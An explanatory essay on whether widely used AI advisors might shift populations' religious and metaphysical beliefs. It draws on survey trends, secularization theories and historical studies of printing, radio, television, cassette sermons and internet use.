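# Could Widespread AI Advisors Change What Populations Believe About Religion and Metaphysics?

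## How religious belief is measured and why it changes

AI advisors are conversational AI systems that people consult for information, guidance or judgement. People sometimes ask them about God, death, scripture or the purpose of living, and a handful of systems answer very large numbers of people at once. Sociologists of religion have long asked whether schools, newspapers and television change what whole populations believe. The same question applies to AI advisors, whose use might make populations less religious, more religious, or religious in a different way.

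When a person tells an AI advisor that life feels meaningless, the advisor might recommend seeing a therapist, sleeping better, calling a friend and volunteering. Or it might recommend most of those things, ask whether the person has a faith, and mention prayer or a local congregation. Both replies are kind, and neither includes a claim about whether God exists. But someone who gets the reply without religion every time, for years, may come to assume that people look for meaning outside religion. Whether this effect adds up to religious change across a population depends on what counts as religious change and what usually causes it.

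### Belief, belonging and practice

Religious belief is what people hold true, religious belonging is which group they identify with, and religious practice is what they do, such as praying or attending services. Survey researchers measure each with its own questions. For belief, the pollsters behind Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 whether they believed in God or a universal spirit, and how certain they were. For belonging, the British Social Attitudes survey uses a blunter question: "Do you regard yourself as belonging to any particular religion?" People who name a religion, or who grew up in one, then get a question on practice: "how often nowadays do you attend services or meetings connected with your religion?" Going to church for somebody's wedding or christening doesn't count. Both wordings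 appear in NatCen's *No revival in sight*, an analysis of the British survey. (Someone who grew up without religion and claims none never gets the attendance question, so a curious newcomer who has started turning up at church, but wouldn't yet call it belonging, doesn't register as a churchgoer.)

A population can change on one of these measures but not on the others. About half of British adults (49%) identify with a religion, but among those who identify as Christian, the share attending weekly fell from 20% in 2018 to 13% in 2025. In Pew's American survey, 46% of the youngest adults and 80% of the oldest identified as Christian, while at least eight in ten at every age believed that people have a soul. *Is There a New Religious Revival?* (Mahlobo and Kotkin, 2026) puts weekly attendance at about 23% for American high-school graduates and 30% for Americans with graduate degrees, although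 belief in the literal truth of the Bible declines with education. It reports that in Europe attendance falls with education, from 15% to 7%. A claim that AI "makes people less religious" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure and the country.

Metaphysical belief is a wider category. It covers any belief about what ultimately exists, such as God, souls, an afterlife, fate or the nature of consciousness, whether or not the belief belongs to a religion. A person with no religion may believe in reincarnation, in panpsychism (the view that everything has some consciousness), or that the universe is a computer simulation. The belief that only physical matter exists is metaphysical too. In Pew's figures, 29% of American adults had no religion, but only 14% did not affirm that people have a soul or spirit, so at least 15 of those 29 points, or about half of the unaffiliated, represent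 people who believed in one. AI advisors could therefore change many people's beliefs about souls without changing the affiliation figures.

### Why religion grows or shrinks

Secularization is a lasting fall in religious belief, belonging or practice across a population. For much of the twentieth century, sociologists treated it as a by-product of industrial society. In *Sacred and Secular*, Norris and Inglehart (2004) made the narrower claim that it depends on existential security, the sense that one's survival is safe enough to take for granted. They argued that people who face poverty, illness or violence rely on religion, and that when a society reduces those risks, people need religion less and their practice and belief erode. Using World Values Survey interviews from eighty societies between 1981 and 2001, they found that religion persisted most strongly in poorer nations and failed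 states and had eroded among the more prosperous people of rich countries. They treated the United States, which was rich but churchgoing, as an exception.

Comparing rich countries with poor ones gives only weak evidence about how belief changes, because the countries differ in much besides safety. With this in mind, Molteni, a sociologist at the University of Milan, reviewed the research, separating studies of a single point in time from those that follow people or countries over time, and a person's own insecurity from that of their surroundings. Molteni also stresses the leading role of socialization, the shaping of children by family and society. If security works mainly on children, a country becomes less religious as its children grow up, rather than as soon as incomes rise. On the security account, what AI advisors tell people about God would hardly matter. AI would make people less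 religious if it brought cheap medicine and steady prosperity, and more religious if it took their jobs and left them frightened.

Cohort replacement is an account of the timetable more than of the motive. The social scientist David Voas has argued, largely from British and European data, that most secularization happens between generations: adults change rather little, older people die, and the younger people who take their place started out less religious. If cohort *c* makes up a share *w<sub>c</sub>* of all adults, and a share *r<sub>c</sub>* of that cohort is religious, then the religious share of the population is

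*R* = Σ *w<sub>c</sub>* *r<sub>c</sub>*

and *R* falls as the older cohorts' weights shrink, even if nobody alive changes their mind. The American numbers give a feel for the pace. According to Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025), 83% of the oldest adults identify with a religion, against 55% of those aged 23 to 30. Suppose a little over 1% of the adult population turns over each year. A gap of 28 points then lowers the national figure by about a third of a point annually, which is slow and also hard to stop.

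Generational replacement explains only part of the American decline, because every cohort also became less religious as it aged between 2007 and 2023–24. A religious upbringing has also become less likely to last. Pew Research Center found that 51% of the oldest Americans from highly religious homes were still highly religious, compared with 28% of 18-to-24-year-olds from such homes. Among those from nonreligious homes, 50% of the oldest and 76% of the youngest were still nonreligious. If Voas is right, AI advice would affect religious belief mainly through the young, either by reaching teenagers while they are making up their minds or by changing what parents pass on, and the full effect would take decades to appear in national averages.

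Peter Berger attributed religious decline to pluralism. In *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), he argued that a religion seems obviously true as long as everyone nearby lives by it, but that believers surrounded by other faiths come to see their own as one option among several. He had changed his mind by *The Desecularization of the World* (1999), where he wrote that most of the world was as religious as it had ever been. In later work he kept only part of the old thesis, arguing that pluralism makes faith less certain and more a matter of choice, but not necessarily rarer. An AI advisor that sets out the Buddhist, Catholic and atheist answers to a question side by side, within a minute, exposes its user to pluralism in a very concentrated form. On Berger's early theory, this would lead to unbelief, whereas his later view implies that more people would believe tentatively or put together a faith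 of their own.

Rodney Stark, Roger Finke and Laurence Iannaccone drew nearly the opposite lesson. They compared churches to firms and argued that the clergy of a state-backed monopoly church grow lazy, whereas competing churches recruit harder and cater to more tastes, so an open religious market raises participation. The contrast between America's many denominations and Europe's established churches gave this view much of its appeal, but the statistical evidence for it proved unreliable. In 2002 Voas, Daniel Olson and Alasdair Crockett pointed out that researchers had computed local religious diversity and local participation from the same membership counts, which produces correlations whether or not competition affects participation. Participation and diversity both rise where a small church happens to be larger than usual, but participation rises and diversity falls where the dominant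 church happens to be larger. If the market view is nevertheless right, cheap AI would help small sects and new preachers produce their own sermons, translations and chatbots, and religion would gain from the added competition.

### The trends before and during the spread of AI

The Christian share of US adults fell from 78% in 2007 to 71% in 2014 and 62% in 2023–24, while the religiously unaffiliated share rose from 16% to 23% and then 29%. Pew surveyed 36,908 people in 2023–24. By then it had moved from telephone interviews to mainly web and paper questionnaires, and it ran a parallel telephone survey to check which answers it could still compare with the old ones. From 2019 to 2024, the Christian share moved between 60% and 64% with no clear trend.

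The levelling-off has continued. *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Smith, Rotolo and Cooperman, 2026) compares Pew's combined surveys from 2025 and 2026 with those since 2020. According to Mbah's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?*, the Pew analysis found that 70% of adults identify with a religion (71% in 2020), 47% pray daily, and 34% attend services at least monthly (33% in 2020). Religion Unplugged's *US Religious Attendance Holds Steady, With Mixed Results For Young Adults* (2026) notes that, on a separate Pew question, 34% also said they had attended in person in the past month, the highest share since Pew began asking. But Pew began asking in July 2020, when the pandemic had closed many places of worship and the figure was 13%.

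AI advisors did not start this plateau, which was visible some years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Religious affiliation may also still be falling. Generational replacement at a third of a point a year would lower it by about two points in six years, and surveys of roughly 5,500 people, the size of Pew's main one in 2026, cannot reliably distinguish a two-point drop from noise. An AI effect of a point or two would be just as hard to detect. Pew's researchers note that stability can last only if today's young adults become more religious as they age, or if a new generation turns out more religious than its parents.

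Norris and Inglehart reported in 2004 that the publics of nearly all advanced industrial societies had become more secular over fifty years, but that people with traditional religious views made up a growing share of the population worldwide. Their share grew because secular populations have fewer children. American and British polls, which supply most of the recent numbers, therefore describe a small and unusual part of the world's believers.

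### The dispute over a revival among the young

Some observers think the plateau is the beginning of a religious revival, meaning a lasting rise in belief, belonging or practice across a population. Mahlobo and Kotkin see "more than a nascent revival" and cite churchgoing among young men, the higher birth rates of religious families and a friendlier attitude toward religion among scientists and intellectuals, though they grant that secularism remains deeply entrenched. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Americans who think religion is gaining influence rose sharply between February 2024 and February 2025, but people can think this without praying any more than before.

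The best American evidence for a revival concerns one narrow age group, people born from 2004 to 2008. These are the figures that Mbah gives from Pew's latest surveys:

| | Born 2004–2008 | Born 2000–2003 | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend services at least monthly | 41% | 27% | 34% |
| Pray daily | 34% | 26% | 47% |
| Call religion very important in their lives | 36% | 27% | 44% |
| Identify with a religion | 59% | 50% | 70% |

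The youngest adults attend services more than the average American but pray less. Among them, men attend more than women (47% compared with 35%), a reversal Pew had not seen before.

One explanation for higher attendance among the youngest adults is that many live with their parents and presumably keep their parents' habits until they leave. As of 2022, 56% of Americans aged 18 to 24 lived in their parents' home. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in 2007, when 52% of the youngest adults attended monthly, compared with 49% of slightly older ones. By 2014 attendance had dropped in both of those groups, and the younger one had fallen behind. Switching also still runs heavily against Christianity. In 2023–24, 26% of adults aged 18 to 24 were former Christians and 5% were converts. But living with parents may not explain everything, because the gap in monthly attendance between the youngest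 adults and the next group up has grown. It was three points in 2007, five in 2014 and six in 2023–24, and is now fourteen, though the series is rough because the age bands differ somewhat from survey to survey. Smith and colleagues leave open whether this is "a turning point or a blip in the data", which seems fair.

The British claim has fared much worse. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on polling by YouGov. According to Fowle, writing in the magazine Premier Christianity, the report found that church attendance rose 56% between 2018 and 2024, and that churchgoing among 18-to-24-year-olds rose from 4% to 16%. Critics objected that other studies showed no such growth. Pew objected that the poll used an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer through adverts or mailing lists, instead of a random sample, according to Christian Today's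 *Bible Society withdraws 'Quiet Revival' report as it admits data was 'faulty'*. The Society stood by the report for almost a year, then withdrew it in March 2026.

The reason was fraud by respondents. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov accepts full responsibility and says it did not apply some of its anti-fraud measures properly. It explains that bogus accounts cluster in hard-to-reach groups, where their owners expect more surveys and rewards. The poll was especially vulnerable because it had set quotas for young people by ethnicity. YouGov estimates that the fraud made "a few points difference" to the main result, a four-point rise in monthly attendance from 8% to 12%, so the error could account for most of the revival.

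A small share of bogus respondents can greatly inflate a poll's estimate of a rare behaviour. Suppose 4% of young adults really go to church, but one respondent in ten is bogus and half of the bogus respondents tick "yes". The poll will show 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%, more than double the true figure. Anyone who uses cheap online polls to look for an effect of AI on religion has the same problem.

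NatCen selects addresses at random for its survey, which shows no revival. In 2025, 4% of British adults under 35 attended a Christian service weekly, compared with 5% in 2017. Among people aged 70 and over, the figure halved from 18% to 9%. Congregations may well look younger because older members have stopped coming.

The Bible Society has since argued that other evidence supports its core themes, including a 2024 Pew survey in which 50% of British Christians aged 18 to 34 attended church monthly, compared with 34% of older Christians. NatCen also finds a gap, but it has been about six points since the pandemic and was seven points before. Attendance rates among Christians can rise without more people going to church, because they also depend on how many people call themselves Christian. If 50 out of 100 young people call themselves Christian and 15 of those attend church, the rate is 30%.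 If 20 who never attended then stop calling themselves Christian, the rate rises to 50% with no increase in churchgoing. Among British adults, 25% of those under 35 now identify as Christian, compared with 52% of those over 55, so this effect probably explains some of the higher attendance rate among young Christians. YouGov has promised to repeat its own survey with tighter controls.

### Direct and indirect influence

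AI advisors could affect these trends directly, through what they say about religion and metaphysics and what they leave out. For example, a reply to someone who finds life meaningless might never mention prayer. AI could also affect them indirectly, by changing the conditions that make people more or less religious, such as work, loneliness, security and the standing of clergy. This indirect influence could reach people who have never asked an AI about God.

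AI might most obviously affect religion through work and economic security, and researchers have already looked for links between automation and religious decline. The direction of the effect is unclear. Mahlobo and Kotkin cite research on the twentieth-century American South, where church membership was higher in counties exposed to swings in the oil price, apparently because congregations supplied emergency cash, food and job referrals when banks and the state did not. Mass layoffs caused by AI might revive that role, while a generous welfare state funded by AI might end it.

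The effect of AI on loneliness, and through it on religion, is just as ambiguous. Mahlobo and Kotkin write that about 10% of religiously observant Americans report having no close friends, and that the share is almost double among people with no faith. Congregations provide company, and an AI companion might replace part of it, in which case attendance would drop while belief stayed the same. It might instead leave people wanting more human contact and send them back to church. A believer who asks an AI advisor about scripture also has one less reason to call the pastor or the imam, even if the answer is orthodox.

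The same technology can therefore strengthen and weaken religious belief at the same time, if its answers favour faith while its economic effects erode it, or the reverse. Researchers can study direct influence by questioning AI systems and by measuring people's beliefs before and after a conversation. Indirect influence doesn't show up in transcripts, so they have to look for it by comparing places or years in which the technology was more or less common.

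## What printing, radio and television did to religion

Economic historians have made similar comparisons for much older technologies, above all the printing press. Johannes Gutenberg invented Europe's first movable-type press in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the abuses of the Catholic Church in his Ninety-five Theses, and within a lifetime much of northern Europe had become Protestant. Luther connected the press with the Reformation and praised it as "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". But the French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought it ridiculous to treat the Reformation as a product of the press.

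### The printing press and the Reformation

Printing gave the reformers cheap pamphlets. The price of books had already fallen by about 85% because of the press, better papermaking and oil-based ink. A typical Reformation pamphlet was about eight pages long, easy to hide, and well suited to being read aloud to people who couldn't read. Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. But the reformers might have won the same cities by preaching alone, so we can't tell from sales figures whether the press mattered.

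Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested the link between printing and the Reformation with data on cities in central and western Europe. He recorded whether each city had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant. This comparison is misleading because printers settled where they had customers, and the Church was one of their biggest, ordering indulgences, prayer books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. A city with a bishop was therefore likely to have a press, and was also likely to be slow to leave the Church.

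Rubin first adjusted for such differences, including population, bishops, universities, political status, trade links and region. This reversed the result for 1560 and 1600, but it only accounts for measured differences. Nobody knows how many people in each city could read in 1450, for example, and literacy could have both attracted printers and affected how a city received Luther.

For this reason Rubin looked for a natural experiment, a situation in which chance or geography, not a researcher, decided who was exposed to something. He used each city's distance from Mainz. Most early printers had been Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and the mix of metals for casting type was a closely held secret. Printing therefore spread outward from Mainz, and a city nearby was more likely to have a press by 1500 than a similar city far away. Mainz had no special part in the Reformation,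 whose centres were Luther's Wittenberg and Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a parallel movement. Once distance from those two cities is accounted for, being near Mainz should have affected a city's religion only by making a press more likely. If cities near Mainz still became Protestant more often than similar cities further away, the press must be the reason.

The size of the effect then comes from a division:

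effect of a press = (gap in Protestant share between near and far cities) ÷ (gap in the share with a press)

Suppose 60% of the near cities and 40% of the far ones had a press, and 50% of the near cities and 40% of the far ones became Protestant. The 20-point gap in presses produced a 10-point gap in conversion to Protestantism, so having a press raised a city's chance of becoming Protestant by 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percentage points. Rubin's calculation treats distance as continuous and uses two regression equations, but the logic is the same.

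His two methods give very different estimates of how much a press by 1500 raised the chance that a city was Protestant:

| | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for measured differences | No clear effect | 9.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Using distance from Mainz | 52.1 points | 43.6 points | 28.7 points |

The journal version, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014), reports only the effect by 1600 in its summary, estimating it at 29 points or more. Rubin attributes the gap between the methods mainly to the Church's early use of printing, which hides the effect of the press in ordinary comparisons. He attributes the effect's decline over the century to presses arriving in more cities, the growing importance of politics and the Catholic Counter-Reformation.

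The argument fails if nearness to Mainz affected religion by any route other than the press. Even a small effect by another route would distort the estimate a lot, because the division magnifies it. In the example above, if trade along the Rhine accounted for five of the ten points, the true effect of a press would be 5 ÷ 20, or 25 points, half the original estimate. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz didn't predict whether a city had a bishop, whether it was a self-governing imperial city, or how fast it grew. Those checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out differences between cities that the records leave out.

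Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts the whole approach. By 1480 more than 120 cities had presses, so it is hard to see why distance from Mainz should still have decided which cities had one in 1500. Zhao suspects a statistical illusion. Neighbouring cities resemble each other in wealth, politics and much else, so distance from almost any point will correlate with almost anything that varies by region. To demonstrate this, Zhao reran an earlier study that had linked Protestantism to distance from Wittenberg, substituting 25 other places for Wittenberg. Distance from 24 of them also appeared to matter. Cities nearer to Rome even appeared more likely to become Protestant, an effect over three times as strong as Wittenberg's, though living near the pope is not a plausible cause of Protestantism.

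Zhao ran this test on Wittenberg, not Mainz, so it doesn't directly refute Rubin, but Rubin's method has the same weakness. Rubin also mentions in his working paper that the result for 1600 disappears under one alternative statistical model. Presses probably helped the Reformation, but how much is very uncertain, since Rubin's two estimates for 1560 differ more than fourfold.

Zhao's data also raise doubts about how far access to ideas explains conversion. Printers in Basel, near the far border of the Holy Roman Empire, had published Luther by the end of 1517. By the time the first territories officially became Protestant, around 1525, presses in 27 cities had issued at least 778 editions of his pamphlets. Almost every part of the Empire had access to Luther's ideas within a few years, but only some parts adopted them.

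### Competition among printers

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, found that competition among a city's printers predicted how much they printed and what it contained. This account draws on an early draft, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), and the final figures may differ somewhat.

About 40% of the cities with printing had a single firm. City councils were at first hostile to the reformers and were also good customers, so a lone printer who published Luther could lose official contracts. In cities with several firms, usually only one had the council's work, so the others risked less by publishing him. Religious conviction seems to have held back few printers. In Erfurt, for example, Johan Knappe published both works by Luther and the papal decree condemning him.

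Cities with more printers may already have been more open to new ideas. To get around this, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers in the decade before the Reformation. A master printer's death tended to break up price-fixing agreements and let new firms into the market, and each death was associated with roughly one more firm in the city. The timing of a death was presumably unrelated to local theology, although an epidemic could spoil the comparison if it killed printers and also turned the survivors against their clergy.

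Dittmar and Seabold classified religious publications as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their titles, which correctly identified 86% of the authors whose allegiance they knew. Across 191 German-speaking cities, an extra printing firm before the Reformation led to about 134 more Protestant publications and about 56 more Catholic ones between 1518 and 1554. Simpler comparisons had suggested that only Protestants gained from competition. Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they can't consistently rule out an equal effect on both sides. The safest reading is that competition increased religious publishing in general, and probably increased it more for the Protestant challengers.

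The publications may also have changed institutions. Cities that printed more Protestant material from 1518 to 1521 were more likely to pass laws reforming worship and schooling by 1554. A typical difference in output was associated with a difference of six to nine percentage points in that likelihood, though one of the four estimates was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

Printing was essential to both Catholic and Protestant reform, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)*, although Protestants printed more, especially in the languages ordinary people spoke. The Catholic Church also tried to restrict the supply of books by issuing indexes of forbidden ones. As Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert describe in *Freedom of the Press*, these covered any author whose ideas conflicted with Catholic doctrine, Protestant or not.

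### Radio and television

Television could weaken religion just by keeping people at home, even if no programme criticised it. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) looked for such an effect in about 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Mountains block television signals to some villages and leave their neighbours with good reception. Olken compared villages within the same district and adjusted for altitude and distance from towns, so the remaining differences in reception were close to accidental.

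Each additional channel was associated with about 14 more minutes of television and radio a day and about 7% fewer social groups in the village. People also became less trusting. Olken found a similar fall in participation across rural Indonesia when he compared the years before and after private television arrived in the 1990s.

Religious groups seem to have escaped most of this. They were mainly Koran study circles, which made up 21% of village groups but 41% of attendance because they met so often. Each extra channel reduced attendance at non-religious groups by about a sixth, while attendance at religious groups rose by 2%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 12%, so a modest loss is possible. Olken didn't establish why religious groups fared better. The religious programmes that private channels showed alongside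 soap operas and films may have helped. Or perhaps villagers gave up the meetings they cared about least, since the largest losses were in neighbourhood associations, school committees and voluntary public works.

In Brazil, television changed behaviour through the kind of life it presented as normal. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas that the Globo network reached in different years. Globo's soap operas were full of small families, and women in areas with a signal went on to have fewer children. Brazil was overwhelmingly Catholic and the Church opposed contraception, but the programmes had this effect without arguing against the Church's teaching. This is probably the nearest precedent for an AI advisor that discusses grief or marriage for years without mentioning religion. The comparison is imperfect because the study measured births rather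 than religious belief, and a woman who has fewer children can remain a devout Catholic.

Broadcasting also gave some clergy enormous audiences. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, attracted tens of millions of American radio listeners in the 1930s. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used the effect of terrain on Coughlin's signal to estimate his influence. Where reception was better, President Roosevelt won a smaller share of the vote in 1936, after Coughlin had turned against him. A priest on the radio could evidently change votes, but election returns don't show whether he changed anyone's faith.

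### Sermons on cassette

The audio cassette is a clearer example of a medium that strengthened an existing faith. Tapes were cheap, anyone with two recorders could copy them, and censors found them hard to stop. Before the Iranian revolution of 1979, supporters of Ayatollah Khomeini passed around recordings of speeches he had made in exile. In Egypt, tapes spread the sermons of Abd al-Hamid Kishk, a preacher who criticized the government, far beyond his mosque in Cairo.

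In *The Ethical Soundscape* (2006), the anthropologist Charles Hirschkind describes people in Cairo who played taped sermons in taxis, shops and kitchens. Many of them treated listening as a religious exercise, hoping that hearing good sermons attentively and often would make them humbler before God and better able to live as they already believed they should. The tapes helped Muslims become more observant rather than converting people to a new religion. Because this happened partly outside the mosques and preachers that the state supervised, the authorities lost some control over religious practice.

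Hirschkind closely observed how the tapes fitted into people's lives, but unlike Rubin and Olken, he had no comparison group. People who wanted to be more devout were presumably the most likely to buy sermons, and Egypt's Islamic revival had other causes too. His work shows how a medium can support piety, but it doesn't measure how much the medium increases piety.

### How AI advisors compare

Printing made religious texts much cheaper. In most languages the major scriptures are already free online, so AI advisors reduce the effort of understanding a text rather than its price. A reader can ask what a difficult verse means, how Catholics and Baptists read it, and what the Greek word was, and get an answer in plain language. In the sixteenth century this usually meant asking an educated person. Dittmar and Seabold describe a common pattern in which pamphlets first reached clergy and educated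 laypeople, who then spread the ideas to everyone else by preaching. If the main obstacle was a lack of explanation, AI advisors could matter more than another cheap edition of the Bible would. Zhao's findings suggest some caution, though, since many cities had easy access to Luther's ideas and stayed Catholic.

AI advisors look like a greater threat to the clergy's control over interpretation than print was. A printed Bible let people read for themselves, but it couldn't answer questions, so a puzzled reader still had reason to ask a preacher. An AI advisor can answer at any hour and without the risk of gossip, including follow-up questions that might be embarrassing to ask a priest. It can therefore replace part of the preacher's job as well as the book. Whether that weakens religion depends on the answers it gives. Many of the cassette-sermon listeners Hirschkind studied in Egypt bypassed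 the official clergy and became more devout.

AI advisors also adapt to whoever is asking, which no earlier mass medium could do. Thousands of people who read the same pamphlet learned the same arguments and could recognize one another as a movement. Two people who ask an AI advisor about the resurrection may get different replies depending on their wording, their earlier conversations and the beliefs they mention. If the advisor mostly follows the user's lead, its effect should resemble that of the cassettes, making both believers and doubters surer of their views. National averages might then hardly change. If it leans the same way with everyone, even slightly, it would act more like the Brazilian soap operas and shift the average.

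That possibility is more serious because so few companies supply the most widely used systems. In the 1520s a printer in Strasbourg could publish what a printer in Cologne would not, and Dittmar and Seabold's results suggest that this kind of competition helped new religious ideas get into print. A company that sells one advisor to Muslims, Hindus, Christians and atheists worldwide is more like a city's only printer, with customers and governments it would rather not offend, so it has good commercial reasons to keep its answers on religion bland. Chatbots built by religious groups would restore some competition, but people have to seek them out, whereas they are already using the general advisor when they ask about practical matters such as a divorce.

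Taking time away from religious activity is the mechanism least likely to carry over to AI advisors. Television takes up hours of an evening, but a question to an AI advisor may take two minutes and replace a longer search. Olken found no measurable loss of religious meetings even in Java, where the extra viewing was substantial. AI companions that people talk to for hours could be different. None of these studies counted private visits to clergy, where the loss may be larger.

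### The limits of a few old cases

Most of what economists know about printing and religion comes from one episode in one part of Europe. Rubin's estimates rest largely on the Holy Roman Empire, because within Spain, Italy, England and Scandinavia the cities in his data all had the same religion, whether or not they had a press. Italy was among the leading centres of early printing and remained Catholic. Rulers had far more influence over religion than printers did in most of these countries. Pettegree and Hall, two historians of the Reformation, accept that the book played a crucial part in Germany but question whether assumptions drawn from the German case hold elsewhere. Java, Brazil, Coughlin's America and Cairo bring the total to about five cases, with different outcomes in nearly every one. That is too few to support a general rule about media and faith.

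The early years of printing would not have helped anyone predict its later effects on religion. By 1500 European presses had produced nearly eight million books, most of them religious and in Latin, and the Church was among the printers' best customers. An observer could reasonably have concluded that printing strengthened Catholicism. Seventeen years later Luther's supporters were using presses against the pope. The Church had used the press first, for administration and worship, but the reformers were the first to run a mass campaign with it, for a cause that many townspeople already half supported. A medium's effect on religion seems to depend heavily on who first learns to persuade people with it, which is very hard to know in advance.

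The four years since ChatGPT's release are a short time by this standard. Four years after the Gutenberg Bible went on sale, printers in Strasbourg were only just producing their own Bible. AI advisors have spread much faster than presses did, so their effects may also come sooner, but earlier media provide no reliable way to estimate how much sooner.

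## Internet use, automation and religious decline

The internet is a much better documented precedent than the printing press, because pollsters were already asking about religion before it arrived. In the United States, the share of people with no religious preference rose from 8% in 1990 to 18% in 2010, while internet use rose from almost nothing to nearly 80%. Many other things changed in those twenty years, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that internet use reduced religious affiliation. Researchers have therefore mostly studied whether individuals who spend a lot of time online are less religious than otherwise similar people who don't.

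### Downey's estimate

In *Religious affiliation, education and Internet use* (2014), Downey, a computer scientist, analysed five rounds, from 2000 to 2010, of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Of 14,948 respondents, 8,951 had answered all the questions needed for the analysis. These covered their current religion, the religion they grew up in, their year of birth, schooling, household income and weekly hours on the web, not counting email.

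Downey estimated how the odds of having a religion varied with web use, holding the other factors constant. The odds are the chance of having a religion divided by the chance of not having one, and an odds ratio below 1 means that web users were less likely to have one. Among the 8,265 people who grew up with a religion, the ratio was 0.82 for those who spent at least two hours a week online and 0.58 for those who spent more than seven. For example, about 88% of college graduates born in 1970 who used the web little still had a religion, which gives odds of 88 ÷ 12, or 7.3. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 4.3, or 81%, so the share was seven points lower among heavy users. Among the 686 people who grew up without a religion, Downey found no clear link between web use and having one.

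Downey then used the model to calculate that 5.1 million more Americans, or between one and two percent of the population, would have had a religion if nobody had used the web. The religiously unaffiliated had grown by about 25 million since the 1980s, so he attributed 20% of the rise to the internet. He attributed 25% to the growing number of people raised without religion, 5% to the spread of college education, and the rest to generational replacement, which he admits isn't really an explanation.

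The 20% figure has a wide margin of error, from about 7% to 29%, and even that range is valid only if the whole link is causal. Downey also does not control for survey year. Between 2000 and 2010, internet use rose among Americans while religiosity fell, so pooling the years without adjusting for this could by itself produce part of the link.

Downey has varied in how firmly he states his conclusion. In Baptist Standard's *Is the Internet bad for religion?* (2014), he said, "We can't know for sure that Internet use causes religious disaffiliation." Downey (2015) repeated the analysis in 34 countries, adding controls for other media use and a second measure, self-rated religiosity from 0 to 10. He could think of no plausible hidden cause that would explain the association, and tentatively concluded that internet use reduces religiosity.

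### Tinkering with religion

The sociologist Paul McClure looked at belief and practice as well as belonging. McClure (2015), in *Tinkering with Technology and Religion in the Digital Age*, used a random sample of 1,714 American adults from the 2010 Baylor Religion Survey. The survey asked how long they surfed the internet on an average day and gave five possible answers, from less than an hour to more than ten. McClure controlled for age, race, sex, education, income, place of residence, number of children, political party and television viewing. (These figures come from a master's thesis, and those in the journal article of 2017 may differ a little.)

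Each step up the five-point scale multiplied the odds of having a religion by 0.71. In a group where 90% had one, one step would lower the share to about 86%. This agrees with Downey's finding. McClure also controlled for political party, which addresses a rival explanation that Downey's analysis left open, since liberals are less likely to have a religion. But missing answers left 1,081 usable respondents, and only about 10% of the sample had no religion, so the result depends on roughly a hundred nonreligious people.

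For belief, McClure measured exclusivism, the view that one religion is true in a way the others are not. Respondents said how far they agreed that all religions are equally true and that people everywhere worship the same God, and McClure combined their answers into a score from 2 to 8. Each step up in internet use lowered the score by 0.19, a small change. One step toward the Democratic end of a seven-point party scale lowered it by 0.24. The score is hard to interpret because an atheist who thinks every religion is false disagrees with both statements. People with no religion scored about as high as evangelicals.

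McClure calls the underlying attitude tinkering: feeling free to try out and combine ideas from several religions, even conflicting ones, without deferring to an institution. In Baylor University's *Using the Internet May Prompt Religious ‘Tinkering’*, he describes people who do this as "free agents". Following Peter Berger's early work on pluralism, he argued that the internet encourages tinkering by exposing people to many rival beliefs. His *Faith and Facebook in a Pluralistic Age* (2016), which drew on three waves of interviews with young Americans, found that users of social networking sites were more likely to think it acceptable to pick and choose beliefs and to practise more than one religion, but weren't more likely to think that all religions are true.

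Internet use had no clear link with attending services or with activities such as Bible study and choir practice. By contrast, people who watched more television attended less, but were no less likely to have a religion and no less exclusive in their beliefs. McClure warns that television may not be the cause, since ill or housebound people watch more and go out less. If the internet results are right, time online loosens people's attachment to one particular faith more than it reduces their attendance.

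### Other explanations for the link

Age is the easiest rival explanation to address. Young people use the internet more and are less religious, which would create a correlation between internet use and lower religiosity even if neither affected the other, but Downey and McClure both adjusted for age.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Someone who loses their faith in a small religious town may have nobody nearby to talk to and may go online to find other doubters. Downey cites the internet's ability to connect doubters as a reason to think it leads people out of religion, but this is just as good a reason to think that people who are already leaving spend more time online. Devout people may also avoid the internet because they distrust what is on it.

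A third factor can produce the correlation without any influence in either direction. Imagine 1,000 people with a restless, questioning temperament and 1,000 with a conventional one. Restless people are more likely to be heavy internet users and more likely to have no religion, but within each group internet use makes no difference at all:

| | Heavy users | Heavy users with no religion | Light users | Light users with no religion |
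|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restless | 700 | 210 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Conventional | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find that heavy users were 50% more likely to have no religion. The odds ratio for having a religion is 0.60, almost the same as Downey's 0.58 for heavy users. Adjusting for temperament would remove the link, but only if the survey had measured temperament.

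Downey argues that any hidden factor would have to be new and growing in the 1990s and 2000s, as the internet was. That is true of a factor that explains the national trend, but a trait such as temperament could affect who uses the internet heavily, as in the table, and push the odds ratio well below 1 without becoming more common. Downey's 20% estimate comes from applying that sort of ratio to the growth in internet use, so it is too high if the ratio partly reflects temperament.

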